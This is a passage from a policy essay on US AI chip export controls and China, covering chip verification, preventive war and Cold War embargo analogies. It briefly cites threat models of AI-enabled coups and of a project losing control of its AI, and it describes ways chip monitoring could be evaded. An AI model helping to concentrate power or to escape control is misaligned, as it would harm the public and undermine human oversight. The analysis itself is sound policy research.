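The memory ban may have reduced Huawei's output by more than that. With unlimited foreign memory, Huawei's output would depend on how many dies SMIC could make. SemiAnalysis thought SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. If it used half and made 10 million, that would be enough for 5 million Ascend 950s, or about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, 1.6 million more than Huawei's estimated output. SMIC's poor yields could make this figure much too high, but it would have to be about twice the true number before the chip ban's largest estimated gain outweighed the loss from the memory ban.

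So far, the controls as a whole have probably reduced Chinese chip production and made what remains more reliant on Chinese suppliers. The reduction could reverse in the 2030s if restrictions on foreign machines help Chinese toolmakers replace them. A government worried about Chinese chips that can't be counted would therefore have reason to keep the equipment and memory bans but loosen the chip ban, if loosening it kept China dependent on foreign suppliers.

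### Whether older chips keep China dependent

David Sacks and others in the Trump administration have argued that selling China older Nvidia chips will slow the development of China's own chips. If Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's H200, they have less reason to buy a worse chip from Huawei, and Huawei then has less money to develop its next one.

Several experts rejected the idea that selling chips to China would keep it from developing its own in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, a briefing held the day after Trump approved H200 sales. Jessica Brandt said that neither selling nor renting chips would stop China's drive for self-sufficiency, because Beijing had chosen that path for strategic reasons. Michael Horowitz said that for 20 to 30 years, attempts to flood the Chinese market and drive out local producers had failed in every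 other kind of product. H200s have since sat in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission, which supports their view.

The shortage of chips in China also weakens the argument. Demand this year exceeds what Chinese designers can supply by at least 1.5 million chips, so Chinese companies could have bought all 879,000 of the H200s and AMD equivalents that Washington approved by May without buying fewer from Huawei. Those chips would have given China about as much extra computing power as Huawei produces in a year.

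Older American chips might displace Huawei's once the shortage ends, but the H200 may no longer be attractive by then. Chris McGuire told the same briefing that Huawei would not really have a chip as capable as the H200 until 2028. Huawei has since moved its Ascend 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027. If that chip doubles the 950's performance, as Huawei plans, it will match the H200's rated processing speed. The United States would have to keep selling China better chips to preserve its dependence on them.

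Software is a better reason to expect some dependence on Nvidia. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, and had to return to Nvidia. The more Chinese developers can use Nvidia's software, the less they will help Huawei improve its own. But this dependence would help enforce an agreement only slowly, because China would keep the chips it had already bought.

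### Counting and checking Chinese chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. According to the paper, an agreement must track new chips, find existing ones and ensure that monitored chips do only permitted work. Seven of the proposals include a register of chip locations, but only three include inspections of chip factories.

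Today, a register could cover most of the world's AI chips using records from TSMC and the three big makers of high-bandwidth memory. Those records would miss a chip that SMIC made with memory from CXMT, so factory inspections become much more important as Chinese production grows.

The table shows which measures depend on American-designed chips and which could also cover Chinese ones.

| Measure | American-designed chips | Chinese-designed chips |
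|---|---|---|
| Register of new chips | Nvidia, TSMC and memory makers can supply records | Needs records from Huawei, SMIC, CXMT and others |
| Factory inspections | Need consent from Taiwan and other producers | Need Beijing's consent |
| Location checks | Washington can make them a condition of sale | Huawei could add them, or inspectors could visit and install cameras |
| Checks built into the chip | Nvidia would have to add them | Huawei would have to add them, and other countries would have to trust them |
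| Checks outside the chip | Need access to the data centre | Need the same access |
| Refusal of new supplies | Washington can stop chip sales | Other countries can only withhold machines, parts and materials |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes methods the United States could introduce within about a year to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Avellar and Grunewald think these methods could also help monitor a later agreement. But the United States can impose them only on chips it has the power to withhold, so chips made in China would need a separate arrangement.

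A Chinese chip register would have to include several designers. Cambricon, a smaller rival of Huawei, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei is looking for customers in Malaysia and Egypt, so inspectors might need access to data centres in other countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that key companies in the supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier, who could compare the chips leaving each factory with those arriving at data centres.

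Poor yields would make it harder for inspectors to count working chips. If a memory factory told inspectors that 25 per cent of its chips worked when the real figure was 30 per cent, it could hide a sixth of its working chips among the rejects. Inspectors would have to test the rejects or watch the factory destroy them.

Inspectors could use methods that don't depend on Huawei's chip design to check what data centres do with Chinese chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes methods that work outside the chip, including monitoring network traffic, using sensors to estimate how much computing takes place, and rerunning part of a declared job to see whether the results match. Koopmanschap and Barten think such methods might work for chips without built-in security, but it is still unclear whether they cover every case. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement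 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a cruder fallback. If inspectors can't determine what a chip is doing, its owner must switch it off, and inspectors check that it stays off.

None of this works on chips that inspectors don't know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that small secret data centres could remain outside the system. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s), according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but might miss smaller ones.

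For a future agreement, the number of Chinese chips matters more than Huawei's share of the world market. If Huawei made 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and inspectors missed 5 per cent, 50,000 would be unaccounted for. Running for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could do about 50 times the computing DeepSeek needed to train V3. Splitting them among small sites would make training harder, but not necessarily impossible. If Huawei made 15 million in 2030 and inspectors missed the same share, 750,000 would be unaccounted for.

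American chips in China can also go untracked. By the earlier estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equal about three-quarters of Huawei's output this year. Nvidia doesn't know where those chips are, and a location check added to new chips won't find them. The chip ban has therefore created a hidden stock of American chips, which would have been smaller if sales had been legal and recorded in a register.

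Chinese chip production matters most if Beijing joins an agreement and later withdraws. Washington could then stop sales of Nvidia chips, but Huawei would keep producing its own. Foreign governments would have some power over Huawei's suppliers as long as those suppliers needed ASML's machines and imported materials. Chinese companies make less than 1 per cent of the light-sensitive chemicals that several types of DUV machine need, according to AI Futures Project. Cutting off these imports would slow new production but not stop it at once, because existing factories might run for months or years on the machines and supplies they had.

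The United States could lose some of that power by using it too early. The MATCH Act, still a bill when James wrote about it in August, would ban both sales and servicing of certain chipmaking machines. The ban could reduce the number of chips China makes before an agreement, which would leave fewer for inspectors to find. But it would also give Chinese factories a stronger reason to replace foreign machines, and leave Washington and its allies with less to withhold if China broke the agreement.

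## Concentrated power, preventive attack and war over Taiwan

The controls could also cause a catastrophe by succeeding. If they kept the most capable AI in the United States, the people who controlled it might be able to entrench their power permanently. Chinese leaders who expected this might try to prevent it by force. China would also have less to lose from a war over Taiwan if it could no longer get chips from the island.

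### Who would hold the power

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) warns that AI could concentrate power both within and between countries. In the extreme, one country, company or even person could hold almost all of it. A country with a temporary lead might make it permanent by seizing sources of power that nobody has yet exploited.

Many supporters of the controls fear that China would be that country. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. An authoritarian government that developed it first might dominate the world permanently, abolish free elections and control its population completely. If the controls make a Chinese lead less likely, they reduce this danger.

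An American lead could also end in tyranny. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in charge of an American superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a successful coup far more likely. A traditional coup needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how AI could remove that obstacle. In its hypothetical case, a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next AI system and gradually use it to gain power.

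Such concentration is not in itself a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone predicting one must also explain how the influence would become harmful and why the available ways of correcting it would fail. It adds that spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe either.

Suppose the controls raise the chance of a decisive American lead by five percentage points and cut the chance of a decisive Chinese one by two. They then reduce the risk of lasting tyranny only if China would be more than 2.5 times as likely as the United States to abuse such a lead. Some people would put that ratio at ten, and others near one. The two percentages are invented, but the controls probably do raise the chance of an American lead more than they cut the chance of a Chinese one, because the United States is already ahead and would have more computing power even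 without them. Most of the months the controls add therefore lengthen an American lead instead of preventing a Chinese one.

The export controls have almost no effect on who controls AI inside the United States. Stronger checks on AI companies and on the government's use of their models would make an American lead safer, which would strengthen the case for the export controls.

### Why a country might strike first

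In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight when war destroys things both of them value. There should usually be a settlement that both prefer to war. One reason they may not reach it is that power is shifting and the country gaining power can't commit to future restraint.

Suppose two countries equally share something worth 100. Either could attack now, with a 50 per cent chance of winning everything, but would lose 15 by fighting. Attacking is worth 50 − 15 = 35, less than the 50 it already has, so neither attacks. Then one country learns that its rival will soon be strong enough to take everything. Waiting is now worth 0 and attacking is still worth 35. The rival could promise to leave it 40, which both would prefer to war, but would have no reason to keep the promise once it was strong.

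*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI and distinguishes two kinds of military advantage. One would let a country subdue its rivals without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroyed their infrastructure. The other, a "strategic monopoly", would overcome nuclear deterrence too, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile missile launcher or by shooting down any missiles fired in return.

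A rival that feared either outcome might sabotage the leading AI project. It could start by secretly degrading training runs and go as far as attacking data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and hope the threat of sabotage will deter every country from trying to dominate. A project that seemed likely to lose control of its AI would also invite sabotage, so the leader couldn't reassure its rivals just by promising not to attack them.

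*Superintelligence Strategy* gives two precedents for preventive attack from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The precedents show that people consider preventive attacks, but they are much weaker evidence that governments carry them out.

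Deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each country can see enough of the other's AI development and can sabotage it, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Export controls could reduce this visibility by making China's computing power harder to judge.

### Whether an AI advantage would be decisive

A decisive advantage may be impossible. To achieve one, a country would have to reduce the expected damage from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that the technical conditions for this are demanding. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon himself doubts it can be done, because countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal even if a superintelligence directed those attempts. Others think espionage would soon erase any lead.

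Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. It is also unclear whether cyber-attacks could eliminate an AI programme. But governments risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

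China's leaders might attack because they believed in a decisive advantage, even if none was possible. Reassurance could reduce that danger. In the example above, let *q* be the chance they give to a decisive American advantage, and *r* the chance they give to the United States keeping its promise to leave them 40. Then:

value of waiting = 50 × (1 − q) + 40 × q × r

The table shows how high *r* must be for China to prefer waiting.

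| Chance of a decisive American advantage (q) | Trust needed (r) if war costs 15 | Trust needed (r) if war costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | None |
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 100% | 88% | 50% |

Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion without using these numbers. Reassuring a rival is difficult if it is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, but much easier if it has doubts. One obstacle they describe is that a penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but be trivial beside the gains from world domination. Another is that a future American government may want different things from the one that made the promise. One measure they consider is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for how AI models behave.

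Export controls probably raise *q* by lengthening the American lead. They may also lower *r*, because a country that restricts a rival's technology looks unlikely to be generous after winning. However, the controls account for only a few months of the lead. Those months hardly change the danger if a military advantage would take years to build, but they matter much more if AI begins to improve so fast that a few months could decide the outcome.

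### What China would lose in a war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would probably stop TSMC's factories there, which gives any country that relies on them a reason to avoid war. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* warns that the controls could make China less dependent on these factories while the United States remains dependent. Chinese leaders might then conclude that a war would hurt the American economy more than their own.

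Chinese AI still depends heavily on Taiwan. On the October figures used earlier, rented, smuggled and licensed foreign chips make up about 42 per cent of China's computing power, and TSMC made nearly all of them. In a war, Chinese companies would lose new deliveries and probably access to their rented chips. Fully enforced controls would cut off most of this supply in peacetime, so China would have less to lose from a war.

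If chip production in Taiwan stopped, the United States would lose far more than China, because TSMC makes most American AI chips, while Huawei can rely mainly on a Chinese factory. Stopping that production would therefore be one of the fastest ways for China to keep the American lead from growing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the destruction of chip supply chains among the most extreme forms of sabotage. Making more AI chips in the United States, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend, would weaken China's motive to stop Taiwanese production, though it might also weaken the US government's interest in defending Taiwan.

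Even so, chips are probably a minor cause of war or peace over Taiwan. The Communist government in Beijing has claimed the island since 1949, decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. A decision to invade would depend more on whether Taiwan moved towards formal independence, whether the invasion seemed likely to succeed and whether the United States would fight. By invading, China would also lose a great deal of trade, including Taiwan's older chips for cars and industrial equipment, which the controls mostly don't restrict.

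The controls could also make war less likely by slowing China's rise. Some theories of war hold that the danger is greatest when a rising country catches up with the dominant one. Delaying that moment would help only if the two countries used the time to reduce the danger. By Fearon's logic, the effect also depends on which country expects to decline. If the United States feared that China was overtaking it, the controls could make Washington feel more secure. But if China expected to fall behind in a decisive technology, the controls would give Beijing a reason to act early.

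### The oil embargo on Japan

The best-known embargo that ended in war is the American oil embargo against Japan in 1941. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. The US government restricted exports of aviation fuel in July 1940 and of scrap iron and steel that autumn. In July 1941, Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, which brought them closer to the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

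On 26 July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, so Japan needed American permission to pay for oil. He seems to have intended to let some sales continue, but the officials who ran the freeze released no money for them. Britain and the Dutch also cut off supplies. In September, Japan's leaders decided to go to war if negotiations didn't succeed soon. Japan later offered to leave southern Indochina in return for oil and other concessions, but the United States wanted it out of all of Indochina and China. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, 19 weeks after the freeze.

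Japan had enough oil for about two years, or less if it fought. Its navy was about 70 per cent as strong as the American one in 1941, but Japanese planners expected American shipbuilding to reduce that to about 30 per cent by 1944. Many of Japan's leaders doubted they could win a long war. They attacked because they expected to be weaker later, and because they could capture the oil they needed in the Dutch East Indies.

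The embargo was not the only cause. Japan's leaders had already accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States on 2 July, when they approved the advance south, but the loss of oil gave them a deadline.

Dale Copeland, a political scientist, uses expectations about trade to explain why economic dependence sometimes preserves peace and sometimes leads to war. A dependent country has a reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, and a reason to fight if it expects to be cut off. Let G be its gain from trade, L its loss from a cut-off and p the chance that trade continues:

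value of peace = p × G − (1 − p) × L

If G = 60 and L = 40, peace is worth 50 to a dependent country when p is 0.9, but −10 when p is 0.3. Peace is worth 0 to a self-sufficient country, because its G and L are both zero. If war were worth −5, only the dependent country that expected to be cut off (p = 0.3) would fight.

Applied to Taiwan, the theory implies that access to chips restrains China only if China expects to keep it. Frequent changes to American rules could therefore do harm, even when some of them loosen the controls. The most dangerous time would be while China still needs foreign chips but expects to lose them all. Once China can make its own, it has no reason to fight over access, but it also loses its reason to protect Taiwan's factories.

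The chip controls differ from the oil embargo on Japan in ways that make war less likely. Without new oil, Japan's ships would have stopped within a couple of years, but chips keep working long after the last delivery. China also has its own chipmakers. Japan could capture oil wells, but Taiwan's factories need foreign machines, imported chemicals and skilled engineers, so an invader probably couldn't keep them running. The United States isn't demanding that China give up conquered territory in exchange for chips, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

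The comparison with Japan is closer in three other respects. Washington tightened its restrictions on Japan in stages, as it has with China, which gave Japan reason to expect worse. Japan also feared permanent military inferiority, and China could come to fear the same if AI began to look decisive. Officials made the oil embargo stricter than Roosevelt apparently intended, and the effect of the November 2026 remote-access rule also depends on how officials enforce it. Beijing seems aware of this problem. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing recognised that American agencies have "different practices" and was being patient, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

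### How China has retaliated so far

China has retaliated mainly by restricting exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. It produces 99 per cent of the world's low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The table lists China's main measures since late 2024.

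| Date | Chinese measure | Context |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States; tightened reviews of graphite exports | Wider American chip controls |
| April 2025 | Restricted seven rare earths | American tariffs |
| October 2025 | Widened the rare-earth restrictions | Trade dispute |
| November 2025 | Suspended measures for a year | Trade truce |
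| June 2026 | Put ten American companies on its export control list and restricted 46 in government procurement | Renewed trade tension |
| 24 November 2026 | Extended the suspension of the 2024 minerals ban to 27 January 2027 | American remote-access rule, eight days earlier |
| 30 November 2026 | Announced export licences for advanced robots, starting on 29 December | American limits on foreign robots in July |

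Of the restrictions in the table, only the December 2024 ban was clearly a response to chip controls. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls the robot controls a tit-for-tat move after similar American restrictions. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives China's official explanation, which is that the robots have military uses such as reconnaissance. Most of the mineral dates come from Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), and the June measures are reported in Seth's *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (2026).

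China's response to the remote-access rule has been mild. Its foreign ministry accused the United States of economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). A week later, Beijing extended its suspension of the minerals ban, when it could have retaliated by letting the ban return. It has kept a separate ban on exports to American military users, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports.

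Beijing may only be waiting. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip restrictions go further. Xi also has reason to want stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027.

China is preparing other kinds of pressure. New rules would let it seize the local assets of multinationals that comply with certain foreign export controls, according to an American government warning described in The Straits Times' *US warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*. A company operating in both countries could be unable to obey both governments. China's Commerce Ministry says its laws are defensive and don't target particular countries (The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*).

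This record counts against the idea that chip controls lead quickly to war. China has limited itself to economic retaliation for four years and suspended some of its harshest measures in return for a truce. It also has an alternative to force that Japan largely lacked, since its mineral controls helped push Washington to back down in 2025. But Japan also kept negotiating for more than a year after the first restrictions on its fuel before it attacked. Chinese leaders have not yet believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, so their restraint so far is weak evidence of what they would do then.

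## Embargoes on computers, machine tools and satellites

The oil embargo on Japan ended in war within five months. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union, China and other communist states, and the superpowers never fought each other directly. This later embargo covered computers and precision machine tools, so it resembles the AI chip controls more closely than the oil embargo does.

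### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris, started with the United States, Britain, France, Italy and the Benelux countries. By 1953 it had 15 members, including West Germany and Japan. It rested on no treaty and could not enforce its decisions, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). At first the United States could use aid as leverage instead. In 1949 it gave Western Europe nearly $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

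CoCom kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. The third list caused most of the arguments, and it grew and shrank with Cold War tensions. CoCom embargoed 86 items in November 1949, 270 items two years later, during the Korean War, and 118 by July 1958. China faced stricter rules than the Soviet Union until 1957.

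A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception, which required every member's approval. In 1977 the members considered 1,087 requests and refused 31. The United States objected to 30 of those. More than a third of all requests came from the United States, but none of these was refused, and some allies suspected Washington of protecting its own exporters. Washington also made concessions to keep the group together. It let Britain sell slower computers to the East while strictly controlling faster ones, as Cain explains in *Computers and the Cold War*.

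A country that blocked a sale on its own could lose the business to a foreign competitor. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the decision nine months later, but a French company won the contract.

### The decision to copy IBM

According to Cappiello's *Minding the Gap* (2010), Soviet computer scientists could still compete with Western ones in the late 1950s, but Soviet industry struggled to mass-produce advanced machines. In an undated CIA record of a CoCom debate, the American delegate called for an embargo on computers partly because they could help the Soviet Union overcome its "serious lag" in production. The embargo therefore probably didn't cause the lag, though it may have prolonged it.

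In 1967 the Soviet leadership adopted a plan that relied on importing foreign computers. Soviet institutes then dropped much of their original work and copied Western models instead. Months before the plan was adopted, the United States had begun to allow licences for production lines that made slower computers in Eastern Europe. Cappiello thinks the two decisions were connected. If she is right, Soviet planners gave up on their own designs when foreign technology became easier to get. David Sacks hopes for roughly the same result if China can buy older Nvidia chips. But Cappiello's evidence is mostly the timing, and the planners also wanted to save money on research.

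The result was the Ryad series, which the Soviet Union developed with its East European allies. Its engineers followed the design of IBM's System/360, a family of compatible computers that IBM had begun producing in 1964–65. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), they chose it because plenty of software and technical information already existed and, more importantly, because a proven design reduced the risk of failure. Soviet-bloc agencies used nearly every available means to collect information about IBM's machines, but IBM's public and confidential documents helped them more than the machines themselves.

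The first Ryad computers went into production in 1972, seven or eight years after IBM's. In the mid-1970s, the CIA estimated the general lag at about seven years and expected it to grow. It predicted that by the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of about 15 years. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the Soviet radio industry, later said that his country had chosen the wrong path.

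Smugglers supplied equipment that the Ryad factories could not. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that two smuggling operations, one in semiconductors and one in American VAX computers, directly helped Soviet missile and aircraft design. But Soviet organisations often bid against one another for the same equipment. A truck factory, arms plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be trying to get the same IBM computer.

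### Embargo or planning

Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the Soviet lag came from the embargo, but factories in the Soviet bloc got very different results under the same restrictions. An unmodified IBM operating system ran without trouble on the East German ES-1040, while Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on the ES-1020, an early Soviet model. The CIA thought the computer factory in Kazan had better engineers than the one in Yerevan. The agency blamed the Soviet Union's problems on poor supply and administration, weak microelectronics, and a lack of maintenance and software support.

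Soviet organisations also made little use of computers. Time magazine reported in the 1970s that the Soviet State Bank, the largest in the world, had no modern computer system for processing cheques, and that shops didn't use computers to track their stock. With few demanding customers, Soviet computer makers had less reason to improve.

The embargo did make it harder for the Soviet Union to solve these problems with imports. CoCom also restricted chipmaking equipment, so it was partly responsible for the weak microelectronics. In 1977 its members approved exceptions for about $168 million of computers for all communist countries combined. The Soviet airline Aeroflot had paid about $5 million each for two large American machines, and at that price $168 million would have bought about 34. The Carter administration refused to sell Moscow a more powerful model, the Cyber 76, because the Pentagon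 used an earlier computer in the same line to interpret satellite data and track Russian submarines, according to Time.

Soviet planning probably caused more of the lag than the embargo did. Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", but the Soviet economy was bad at making computers and at using the ones it had.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

In April 1981 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine agreed to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines, each two storeys high, for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The machines could move along nine axes at once, but CoCom allowed exports of machines with only two. Both companies told their governments that they were exporting two-axis equipment, according to Wicken's *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988). Toshiba Machine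 sold four more machines, with five axes, in 1983. The two orders were worth about $28 million.

Customs officials in Japan and Norway relied on the companies' paperwork and noticed nothing wrong. According to one account, the sale came to light because a former employee of a Japanese trading company wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Norwegian police later found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 control systems to the Soviet Union since 1974.

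Some American politicians claimed that the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its previous level, which would have made them much harder to track. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

Wicken's evidence points to a smaller effect. Norwegian defence researchers estimated that Soviet submarine noise had been halving about every three years. At that rate, noise takes about 13 years to fall to a twentieth, so the machines would have had to produce 13 years of progress almost at once. The Soviet navy had also introduced a quieter class of submarine in 1981, before Toshiba delivered any machines, and an American spy ring had been revealing to the Soviets how the US Navy tracked submarines. Experts thought Soviet workers could already finish quiet propellers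 slowly by hand. The machines let the shipyard make many more of them, which mattered to a navy with about 300 submarines.

A machine tool produces parts for years, so a single illegal sale can do lasting damage. The closest equivalent today is a smuggled lithography machine, which helps make new chips year after year, whereas a few thousand smuggled AI chips add a fixed amount of computing power.

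### Whether the embargo made the Cold War safer

The sale hurt the US Navy, but its effect on the risk of nuclear war is unclear. In the 1980s the navy planned to hunt all Soviet submarines in a war, including those carrying nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders who expected to lose those missiles might have fired them early. Quieter submarines would have eased that fear, but they could also have come closer to the American coast and shortened the warning of an attack.

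Histories of CoCom rarely discuss global catastrophic risk. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), a leading study of the committee, is mainly about why its members cooperated. He argues that they did so most readily when Washington limited the embargo to goods of clear military value and followed the rules itself. In *Western Economic Warfare 1947–1967*, the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson thought the embargo had done little to weaken Soviet military power and had tied Eastern Europe more closely to Moscow.

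Others credit Western technology with ending the Cold War. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote that American superiority in military technology had perhaps done more than anything else to defeat the Soviet Union. Cappiello thinks the computer gap hastened the collapse of communism. Even if both are right, the embargo could have made the years before the collapse more dangerous.

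Soviet leaders reacted to falling behind in different ways. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that his country couldn't catch up in military technology without an economic revolution. He saw the computer gap as a reason for reform. The KGB reached a more frightening conclusion using a computer model that compared Soviet and American power, according to a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Soviet leaders felt safe if their country had at least 60 per cent of American strength, but by 1984 the model's estimate was 45 per cent. In those years Soviet agents were searching for signs of a surprise American attack. The embargo added to that fear, but it can have caused only a small part of it, since the United States was also building new missiles.

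Better computers might have made Soviet false alarms less likely, but they didn't prevent false alarms in the United States. The American warning system wrongly reported large Soviet attacks in 1979, when someone loaded a training exercise into it, and in 1980, because of a faulty chip.

The evidence on arms control is better, and it suggests the embargo was not a serious obstacle. While CoCom was operating, the two superpowers signed the partial test ban in 1963, the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972 and, only months after the Toshiba scandal, a treaty banning medium-range missiles in December 1987. Trade disputes outside CoCom didn't end the talks either. In January 1975 the Soviet Union cancelled a trade agreement because Congress had tied it to Jewish emigration, but negotiations on nuclear weapons continued and produced another treaty in 1979.

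Those treaties are only a partial guide to AI, because they limited missiles while CoCom restricted computers. Moscow could accept a limit on missiles and still try to get better computers. An AI agreement, however, would probably have to limit the use of the same chips that the export controls withhold.

### The satellite rules of 1999

In March 1999 the United States began to regulate exports of commercial satellites and their parts as if they were weapons. Congress had ordered the change after American companies helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches. A foreign company that used a controlled American part in its satellite now needed American permission to launch it from China.

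The European manufacturer that became Thales Alenia Space responded by designing satellites without such parts. It advertised them as "ITAR-free", after the American arms regulations. Chinese rockets launched several of them, and China still got satellites while American suppliers lost sales.

Despite their label, these satellites still contained some American parts. In 2013 the American company Aeroflex settled charges that it had exported electronic parts without the right licences, including parts used in the satellites. Thales then gave up the product line. Congress had meanwhile allowed the government to move most commercial satellites back under looser export rules, except for sales to China.

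### What carries over to AI chips

The clearest lesson is that embargoes are hard to enforce. CoCom's members often lost track of equipment once it left the factory, and sellers could lie about what it was or who would use it. The United States has the same problem with AI chips, as the missing Megaspeed servers show. Galeev and Sastry recommend a register of chips for this reason.

The satellite case is a warning mainly about chipmaking equipment. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could try to replace American components if the rules cost them too many sales, whereas no foreign company outside China can yet replace Nvidia at the frontier. CoCom brought most of the advanced economies into one embargo but had to control goods that many companies could make. The AI chip controls depend on far fewer companies, but no comparable committee holds their governments to a common policy.

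China is also much better placed than the Soviet Union was. Its companies compete for customers, sell abroad and have recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC. Soviet computers rarely sold even in the rest of the Eastern bloc. Chinese companies and local governments have hoarded chips inefficiently, much as Soviet agencies did, but Beijing is trying to coordinate them.

In the 1970s the Pentagon used some of the most powerful computers available. Now a new iPhone may contain 3-nanometre chips while the latest American stealth fighter still uses 90-nanometre ones, according to Bradford, Li and Waxman in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*. An embargo on the newest chips therefore affects civilian companies first and does little to stop China from building weapons that run on older chips.

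The biggest difference is how quickly a rival can catch up. Soviet engineers needed about seven years to match an IBM computer, partly because they had to build factories and train people to maintain the machines. Chinese developers have been matching American AI models in four to eight months. Abiri argues that AI, as software with both civilian and military uses, spreads too fast for any lead to last. Chips take longer to copy, so a country can often match a model long before it can make the chips that trained it.

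## Nuclear and missile supply controls

Governments have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons since 1946, so there is a long record of how countries respond when others refuse to help them. Each case raises three questions: whether the refusal delayed the programme, what the country used instead, and whether the world became safer. These questions are separate because a country may lose many years and still turn to a more dangerous substitute.

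### Britain and China

British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, and in 1944 President Roosevelt agreed with Winston Churchill that their countries would keep cooperating after the war. The McMahon Act of August 1946 ended most of that cooperation by severely restricting what American officials could tell other countries about nuclear technology. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and its success without American help helped persuade Congress to relax the law in 1958 so that cooperation could resume.

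The Act may also have made British reactors less safe. When engineers designed the two reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, they knew little about how graphite stores energy under radiation. American scientists knew more, but the law limited what they could share. In October 1957 one of the reactors caught fire while its operators were releasing that stored energy, and radioactive iodine spread across the countryside. American secrecy was at most one cause. The British government was also running the reactors hard to make material for its hydrogen bomb, partly because it hoped the bomb would persuade the United States to cooperate again.

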